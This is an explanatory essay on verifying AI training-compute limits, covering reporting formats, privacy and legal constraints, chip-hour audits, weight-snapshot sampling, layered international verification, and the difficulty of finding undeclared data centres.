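Suppose a regulator wants to know whether any of a provider's 400 customers used more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training between September and December. One customer did, training a model on 4,000 H100s. It used 1.1, 2.9, 3.4 and 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the four months, for a total of 1.06 × 10²⁵.

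The provider could send the regulator raw logs, which would come to about 1.5 TB for that customer alone at nine readings a second. The regulator could then recalculate the total, look for missing chips and test whether any job labelled as inference was really training. But it would also learn when each of the 400 customers ran experiments and when those experiments failed, and perhaps something about their models. Anyone who broke into the regulator's systems could learn the same.

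Monthly totals would reduce the disclosure to 1,600 numbers. The regulator could combine them across months and providers and check them against an upper limit calculated from billing hours, but it could not tell whether the provider had used the right number format or missed some disguised training. The totals would also show roughly when the large run began. If January's figure dropped to almost nothing, a reader could guess that a launch was near.

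A signed yes-or-no answer discloses much less. The signature prevents the provider from denying its answer later, but it doesn't make the answer true. Signed reports from the on-chip meters that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes would give more confidence that the figures came from the right hardware. An honest answer could still be wrong, because providers may not be able to tell reliably from the data they hold that a training job exceeded a threshold. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open question. A "no" also doesn't show whether the total was 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the threshold, so the provider should have a third answer for totals too close to the threshold to judge reliably.

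The most serious weakness of yes-or-no answers is that nobody can add them up. If the customer had split the same run equally between two providers, each would have counted 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and truthfully signed "no". One remedy is *secure multi-party computation*. Each provider splits its total into random-looking parts and sends them to several independent computers, which jointly work out whether the sum passes the threshold without any of them seeing a provider's total. This method can't correct a false total or recognise a customer that used two names.

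Repeated answers also disclose more than a single one. If answers are given daily, a change from "no" to "yes" shows when the total crossed the threshold to within a day, rather than to within three months if they are given quarterly. A regulator that could choose a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible totals with every question, and after ten questions would know the total to within about a thousandth of the original range. The rule should therefore fix the threshold and the reporting dates.

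A sensible compromise would combine all three approaches. Providers would sign yes-or-no answers for most customers and send totals to a single body for any customer above, say, a tenth of the threshold. They would keep the raw logs but store hashes of them with an outside party, so that if an answer looked wrong, the regulator could demand the logs and check that they hadn't been altered.

### Why random noise does not suit a threshold

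*Differential privacy* adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one customer. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Each customer's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1.

This works well for large totals. If a customer can use at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 2 × 10²⁵ divided by ε. If ε is 1 and all customers together use 10²⁷ FLOP, the typical error is 2 per cent, which is good enough for national statistics.

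The same noise makes an answer about one customer unreliable. The customer in the example, at 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would appear to be over the threshold only 51 per cent of the time, while a customer that had trained nothing would appear to be over it 30 per cent of the time. Even if none of the other 399 customers had trained anything, the regulator would get about 121 false flags.

A better way of adding noise would not solve this, because differential privacy conceals what any single customer did, which is what the regulator wants to know. Suppose the system has to flag 95 per cent of customers that pass the threshold, so it answers "no" for only 5 per cent of them. With ε at 1, it can answer "no" for at most 2.7 times as large a share of the customers that trained nothing, or about 14 per cent, so it would wrongly flag at least 86 per cent of them. To catch 95 per cent of large runs with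 one false flag per 10,000 innocent customers, ε would have to be at least 9.2. A flag could then be about 9,500 times as likely for a customer that passed the threshold as for an innocent one, so the answer would reveal almost exactly what the noise was supposed to hide.

Noise can still protect smaller secrets. If a customer wants to hide only whether it ran a particular experiment of up to 10²² FLOP, noise of about that size is enough. That is a thousandth of the threshold, so the large run would remain visible.

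### Legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people. Account names, prompts and internet addresses are often personal data, but a GPU's temperature normally is not. An organisation must collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and delete it when that purpose ends. An operator therefore can't assume it may reuse billing records for an audit, or keep request logs indefinitely in case a verifier asks for them. The regulation usually still applies after names are replaced with codes if the operator can match the codes to people. Sending personal data to a verifier outside the EU requires a further legal basis.

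Trade-secret law in the EU and the United States protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that gave its logs to an auditor without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its claim to protection. Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, authorities must keep trade secrets confidential and request only data that is strictly necessary. A regulator that asked for raw logs when monthly totals would be enough might struggle to justify the request.

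Cloud contracts usually bar the provider from disclosing a customer's confidential information unless the law compels it. Heim and colleagues found that providers share records in response to enforceable government requests. A voluntary audit is not such a request, so the provider needs the customer's consent. The simplest way to get it is to agree before the work starts on a clause specifying which records an auditor may see and how long the auditor may keep them.

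### Is chip monitoring a form of surveillance?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the chip rules in Plan A, a proposal for joint US and Chinese regulation, are much like the rules the United States already applies to medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. He is replying to critics who object to any monitoring, several of whom called the Plan A rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Under the medicine rules, factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies must show that they are secure, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors across the state can consult. Most people who don't make these medicines barely notice. Alexander expects the chip rules to be easier to impose because chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies. He guesses that the rules might raise chip prices by a few per cent.

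The comparison with the medicines database is convincing for a register of chips, which contains information about companies. It is less reassuring for other records, because the medicines database holds sensitive facts about individual patients. In AI, the closest equivalent is a log of what people asked a model. A limit on training compute can work without anyone reading these logs, but a rule about who may use a model, and for what, is much harder to check without them. The surveillance objection is therefore stronger against deployment rules than against compute thresholds.

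Alexander accepts that enforcement can expand government power, citing drug prohibition, which led to unannounced police raids. Chip rules could have a similar effect if developers hid training runs across many small sites, as in Rahman's simulations, because inspectors would then have reason to search ordinary business premises. Plan A would also eventually put software in the chips that lets either government stop them from running, which is a power of control rather than observation and has no real parallel in medicine regulation.

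### Assurance and secrecy between states

Governments also have secrets to protect. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. It opens with the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would have needed inspections, which would also have given each side a chance to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

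The article considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a set size. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, utilisation and network traffic. The inspector could also learn from these how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support military work. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Better AI would help inspectors detect violations, but also extract secrets from the same data, perhaps years after collecting it.

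Physical separation would reduce the problem. The article cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, with biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere between the two because they are large and visible but can serve commercial and military users at once. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping them away from sensitive military facilities.

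The article also proposes a design requirement called *filterability*. A monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Whether this can work against a determined state is conjecture, according to the article.

Verification conflicts with confidentiality more under some measures than others. If an operator gives a rival state a hash of each day's logs, the rival gains assurance that nobody will alter them later and learns almost nothing else. The conflict is greater when the rival asks to see the logs themselves. Two governments could therefore start with hashes and negotiate separately over when an inspector may read the logs and on whose machine.

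## Carrying out the audit and acting on gaps

Once an inspector has permission to read the logs, the order of the work matters, because an operator that knows which chips the inspector will examine can prepare their records in advance. A sensible audit has six steps:

1. Fix the chip inventory.
2. Freeze the logs.
3. Reconcile the records with one another and account for every chip-hour.
4. Choose chips and jobs at random and check them closely.
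5. Question the operator about discrepancies.
6. Record a finding, with the confidence that the evidence supports.

### The inventory and the logs

The auditor builds the inventory from the chip seller's delivery records, the operator's own list and a count on site, then asks about every serial number that does not appear in all three. A chip missing from the count may be away for repair, in which case there should be a repair ticket, or it may be running in another building. The count is complete only if the auditor sees every room. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks plants against their plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar checks for AI data centres.

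Before the auditor names any chips, the operator must freeze the logs by switching off automatic deletion and giving the auditor a signed tree head for each log. The auditor also collects records that the operator does not control, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another, a set of timestamped hashes of all traffic through the data centre's connection to the outside world. These work like the hashes from taps inside the site, but one connection is much easier to tap than thousands of cables between servers. However, someone inside the building could start a run on data already stored there and carry the weights out on a drive, so the method also needs control over what enters and leaves the site.

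The auditor can then compare the records in pairs.

| Records to compare | What a mismatch could mean | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log and on-chip counters | Chips with no assigned job were working | Engineers were testing repaired chips |
| Declared idle hours and measured power | Chips declared idle were busy | The meter also covers fans and storage |
| Declared training runs and saved checkpoints | Someone trained an undeclared model | The file is a backup copy |
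| Tenants' bills and scheduler hours | Someone used chips off the books | The operator gave a refund after an outage |

### A month at a site with 100,000 H100s

In a 30-day month, a site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million installed chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares 40 million hours of training and 22 million of inference, and its logs show 8 million of idle time and downtime. The remaining 2 million chip-hours are unaccounted for.

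At 16-bit precision and an MFU of 40 per cent, those 2 million hours are enough for about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 7 million hours, nearly 10 per cent of the month's total. The gap is therefore too small to contain such a run, provided the other 70 million hours are accounted for correctly.

Idle time is the easiest of these figures to get wrong, because no customer pays for it and it produces no output that would confirm it. An error of one percentage point of installed time equals 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows the effects of larger errors.

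| Idle time and downtime | Unaccounted chip-hours | Possible hidden work at 16-bit | Possible hidden work at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million, as declared | 2 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Really 7 million | 3 million | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Really 6 million | 4 million | 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Really 3 million | 7 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

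An honest operator could make a 2-million-hour error by counting the same time twice. Chips in a training job wait while the job saves checkpoints or recovers from crashes. If they wait for 5 per cent of the 40 million training hours, they spend 2 million chip-hours waiting. The scheduler counts these hours as training, while a program that reads the on-chip counters may count them as idle. Subtracting both figures removes the hours twice, which makes the gap look 2 million hours smaller than its true size of 4 million. At 8-bit precision, 4 million hours is enough for the hidden run. The auditor can prevent double counting by assigning each minute of each chip's time to exactly one category.

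A gap that is harmless in one month can also add up. If 2 million chip-hours go missing every month, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could fit into three and a half months of gaps. The auditor therefore has to keep a running total of the missing hours and check which chips they belong to. If 2 million hours are spread evenly, each chip is missing 20 hours a month, or 40 minutes a day, which restarts and poor record-keeping could easily explain. The same total could also come from about 2,800 chips missing for the whole month, and if those chips share a fast network, the operator needs to explain the gap.

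So far the verifier has accepted that the declared jobs needed the hours the operator assigned to them. Baker and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the verifier calculates the operations in the declared work and then the chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed for them. This can catch padded declarations, but it can also make an inefficient operator look guilty. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 50 per cent and the site's honest training achieved 35, then 12 million of the 40 million training hours appear unexplained, which would be more than enough for the hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an MFU that operators can achieve in practice, and help inefficient operators to reach it.

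### How many chips and jobs to check

The accounts limit how much hidden work is possible, but only if their entries are true. A random sample tests the entries. The number of checks needed is

n = ln(1 − detection probability) ÷ ln(1 − violating share)

The auditor must sample about 299 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in violation if 1 per cent of all the chips are, and about 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. The same calculation gave the number of requests to rerun when checking which model answered.

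The formula assumes that the auditor draws from a complete inventory, since an unlisted chip cannot be selected, and that the operator can neither predict nor influence the draw. If the auditor and operator do not trust each other, each can commit to a secret random number and later reveal it, and the sample can be determined from both numbers. The formula also treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small share of the site's chips.

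The least realistic assumption is that checking a violating chip always reveals the violation. If the check reveals it only half the time, the auditor needs to check 598 chips instead of 299. The check also has to avoid false alarms. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of about 3 per cent, 299 checks of honest work would produce about nine false alarms, so the auditor would need to look at each job's settings and files as well as its telemetry.

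It is also much better to sample by chip and time than by job. The auditor picks a random chip and a random minute, then checks what that chip was doing. Suppose the site ran 5,000 jobs and mislabelled one, a large training run that took 10 per cent of the chip-hours. An auditor who gave every job an equal chance would have to check 4,750 jobs for a 95 per cent chance of selecting that run. Sampling by chip and time gives a 95 per cent chance of selecting it at least once in thirty checks. It also covers chips that had no job.

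If 299 of these checks all find nothing wrong, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that false entries cover less than 1 per cent of the chip-hours. One per cent is 720,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of what the hidden run needs.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

An auditor who arrives weeks later can check what a chip computed only if a trustworthy record survives. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chip itself keep this record.

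During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights. At random times, the firmware would pause the chip, copy those weights to the operator's storage, and either keep a hash of the copy on the chip or send the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The times have to be random because an operator that knew them could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

Inspectors would then choose chips at random. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator could send the chips to a neutral site if it did not want inspectors in its building.

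Because a hash of the weights does not show how the operator produced them, the operator must also supply a *training transcript* for each snapshot, containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them on a trusted machine, and tests whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to calculate the run's total compute or check what data the run used. The operator hands over only hashes at first, and the full transcript never leaves the trusted machine.

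Shavit's sampling formula is essentially the one above, except that it multiplies the violating share by the chance that a chip stored a snapshot. If a chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95 per cent over 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, he calculates that 771 inspections a year, or about 64 a month, give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would require 24,300 inspections a year, a number equal to nearly a quarter of the owner's chips.

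The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before a run crosses the threshold looks the same as one from a legal run, so a run must go well past the threshold before incriminating snapshots are likely. A verifier can compensate by setting its own threshold at half the legal threshold.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90 per cent chance of catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. If they were all as fast as Shavit assumed, monitoring them would take about 470 inspectors, which is still a small agency.

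The transcript test is the weakest part. Researchers have forged transcripts that passed earlier versions of it, which were meant to settle who owned a model. An operator hiding a run has two advantages over such a forger. It knows the real transcript, and it may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a short random seed can reproduce.

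Making the operator commit to its data and settings before training would help further, but Shavit notes that this is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes. This limitation is more serious now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he expects some chips to be exempt. An operator hiding a training run would have an obvious reason to use those chips.

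Existing chips may never have this firmware. Without it, the transcript test is still useful for checking runs that a developer has declared, but not for finding undeclared ones.

### From a discrepancy to a finding

When the auditor finds a discrepancy, it should ask a narrow question that the operator can answer with a record. For example, "What were these 64 servers doing between 3 and 9 November?" should produce repair tickets, crash reports or job names, which the auditor can compare with the frozen logs and the power readings. A broad question such as "Where did the 2 million hours go?" lets the operator give a general answer about maintenance. If the operator offers an explanation without a record to support it, the auditor should still treat the hours as unaccounted for.

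The finding should state what the evidence rules out and what it does not. For the site above, if measurement error could add another 1 million hours to the gap, it might read:

> The records account for 70 million of 72 million installed chip-hours. After an allowance for measurement error, the remaining hours could have supplied at most 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. Checks of 299 random chip-minutes found no false entry. The auditor concludes with high confidence that nobody completed an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP using only this month's compute on the listed chips. The finding does not cover runs that began earlier or used chips elsewhere.

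"High confidence" here is a judgement rather than a calculated probability, because the sample's 95 per cent figure accounts only for sampling error, and no formula gives the chance that the operator spoofed every sensor. An auditor should also be free to report that the evidence is inconclusive. If the only choices are "compliant" and "in breach", the auditor will have to pick one even when the evidence is weak.

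### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues ask how several kinds of evidence could work together against a state that is determined to cheat. A verifier has to establish that the declared work happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that known sites did nothing else, and that there are no hidden sites. A cheating state will choose whichever requirement is easiest to evade, so excellent evidence on three of them is worth little if the evidence on the fourth is weak. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four requirements.

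| Layer | Evidence it provides | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code, data and model behind each result | Some features are on sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Copies of data moving between chips | Unsolved analysis; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical measurements, combined with reruns of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; possibly millions of sensors to make and install |
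| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | Available soonest; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | In use already; hard for other countries to check |

Until there is much more research, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers. Upgrading chips already in use would be expensive. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

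That assessment dates from July 2025, and the sensor layer has advanced since then. Kimpson has detected disguised training by measuring the current flowing into a real GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues have detected it from the power draw of a simulated site. Neither result is close to a tested system for 100,000 chips, so the overall assessment probably still holds.

The layers can strengthen each other, because a state that wanted to fool the sensors would need people to tamper with them, and any of those people might talk. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, so many people would have to keep a project of that kind secret. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI could reduce the number of staff needed, which would weaken the three layers that depend on people.

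The six layers are also not fully independent. If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it about 94 per cent of the time. But a security service that confined a project to a few loyal people would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at once. Taps and sensors would both fail if someone found a way to open their sealed cases without leaving a mark.

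A cheater could also combine small violations. The 2 million unaccounted hours in the example could supply more than a quarter of the hidden run, and an undeclared site could supply the rest. To account for such combinations, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part of the verification below the overall limit, perhaps at half of it.

### The comparison with nuclear accounting

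Much of this borrows from nuclear inspections. At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the closing stock. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*. It is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error, so inspectors check whether it is larger than error can explain. The same test applies to unaccounted compute. Shavit also points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a permitted or a prohibited model.

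A compute audit depends more heavily than a nuclear audit on records made at the time, because nobody can measure last month's chip-hours afterwards. An inspector who doubts the closing stock of plutonium can weigh it again.

The product of a violation is also harder to recover than diverted plutonium, which inspectors can take back if they find it. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy without leaving a trace at the site where it was trained. Auditors who find the missing hours six months later may have grounds for a penalty, but they cannot undo the training.

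The amount that matters also changes faster for compute than for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed compute threshold could protect less over time even if a verifier checked compliance perfectly.

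### Responses and the cost of a false accusation

In nuclear inspections, the IAEA looks for breaches and governments decide what to do about them, usually through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with requests for clarification, then focused investigations and more intrusive monitoring, and finally temporary pauses and partial penalties. War on the Rocks describes an agreement in which the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. The steps for the example site might look like this.

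| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 million unaccounted hours, scattered across the site | Written request for an explanation |
| The same gap next month, on one group of connected servers | Full job, storage and network logs for those servers |
| Outside power readings contradict the declared idle time | Inspection on site and extra sensors on the suspect racks |
| The operator refuses agreed access or deletes frozen logs | Finding of a procedural breach; pause of the suspect servers |
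| An undeclared checkpoint, with enough missing compute to have produced it | Finding of a hidden run, and the agreed penalties |

The early steps should require few resources because most suspicions will probably be wrong. Suppose one site in fifty is cheating, and an audit flags 90 per cent of cheating sites and 5 per cent of honest ones. The chance that a flagged site is cheating is only 27 per cent. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the site, the chance rises to 87 per cent, provided that the two tests' errors are independent.

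Accusing an honest operator can be expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, pausing all 100,000 chips for a week costs about $34 million in lost rent, and some tenants may not come back. Pausing only the 2,800 suspect chips costs less than $1 million. Between states, a false accusation could also end the agreement or lead the accused state to restrict inspections in return.

Delay is also risky because about 9,750 H100s could finish the hidden run in a month. An investigation that allows 30 days for each reply might therefore end after the training does. Short deadlines and narrow pauses seem a better compromise than waiting for certainty.

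Shavit argues that refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit. This inference is reasonable if the request was within the agreed limits, but a state might also refuse because the servers run secret military work. It would be fairer to record the refusal as a procedural breach, an option Baker and colleagues mention, and to keep it separate from any finding about training.

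The verifier also has to decide who is to blame, since a tenant may have deceived an honest cloud provider or the two may have worked together. If the law requires providers to report suspicious use, a provider that promptly reported its tenant has a good defence, while one that missed an obvious violation would need to explain why.

### Who should hold the evidence

| Holder | Advantages | Disadvantages |
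|---|---|---|
| Operator | Already has the records; no new party sees them | Can withhold records, or alter any that it has not sealed |
| Private auditor | Technical skill; a contract can protect secrets | The operator usually pays; no power to search elsewhere |
| Regulator | Can demand records and impose penalties | Might leak or reuse the data; a rival state would not trust it |
| Joint international body | Can be acceptable to rival states | Slow to set up; has no intelligence service of its own |

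Under a domestic law, the operator can keep the sealed logs, an auditor can carry out routine checks, and a regulator can demand the logs after a suspicious result. Heim and colleagues favour a similar division of roles for cloud customers.

Rival states need a different arrangement, because neither would accept the other's regulator. An article in War on the Rocks describes a jointly governed secretariat that would receive a narrow set of records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when they do not match. Baker and colleagues think states may trust a third party more than each other, but expect that it would take longer to set up and might work less well. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Each state would probably keep spying anyway, and could pass on what it learned.

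### Undeclared sites

None of these institutions can audit a site it doesn't know about, and even perfect logs from every declared site would contain no record of a run at a hidden one. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and one with 1,000 could do it in less than ten months.

Large sites are hard to hide from satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that small. In the test behind this estimate, a program scanning satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

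Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if sites are deliberately concealed, even those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s are impossible to rule out. Electricity records might not reveal them either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might be able to power a large site without using the grid.

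A state could put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or visual surveillance could reveal them, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated the question. Baker and colleagues observe that few companies have built such sites, so a state that hired one would risk a leak from the company's staff.

Counting chips from the factory onwards is more promising than searching for buildings, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. But a register started now would not locate the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them, though this does not show where the chips are. The paper's guess is that further work would still leave around a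 million untraced.

People may be the best source for the rest. Baker and colleagues propose having employees visit an office that the verifier controls. All visits would be the same length, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. The verifier would not know to invite the staff of a hidden site, so it would also need to talk to chip suppliers, construction workers and the engineers who install power and cooling.
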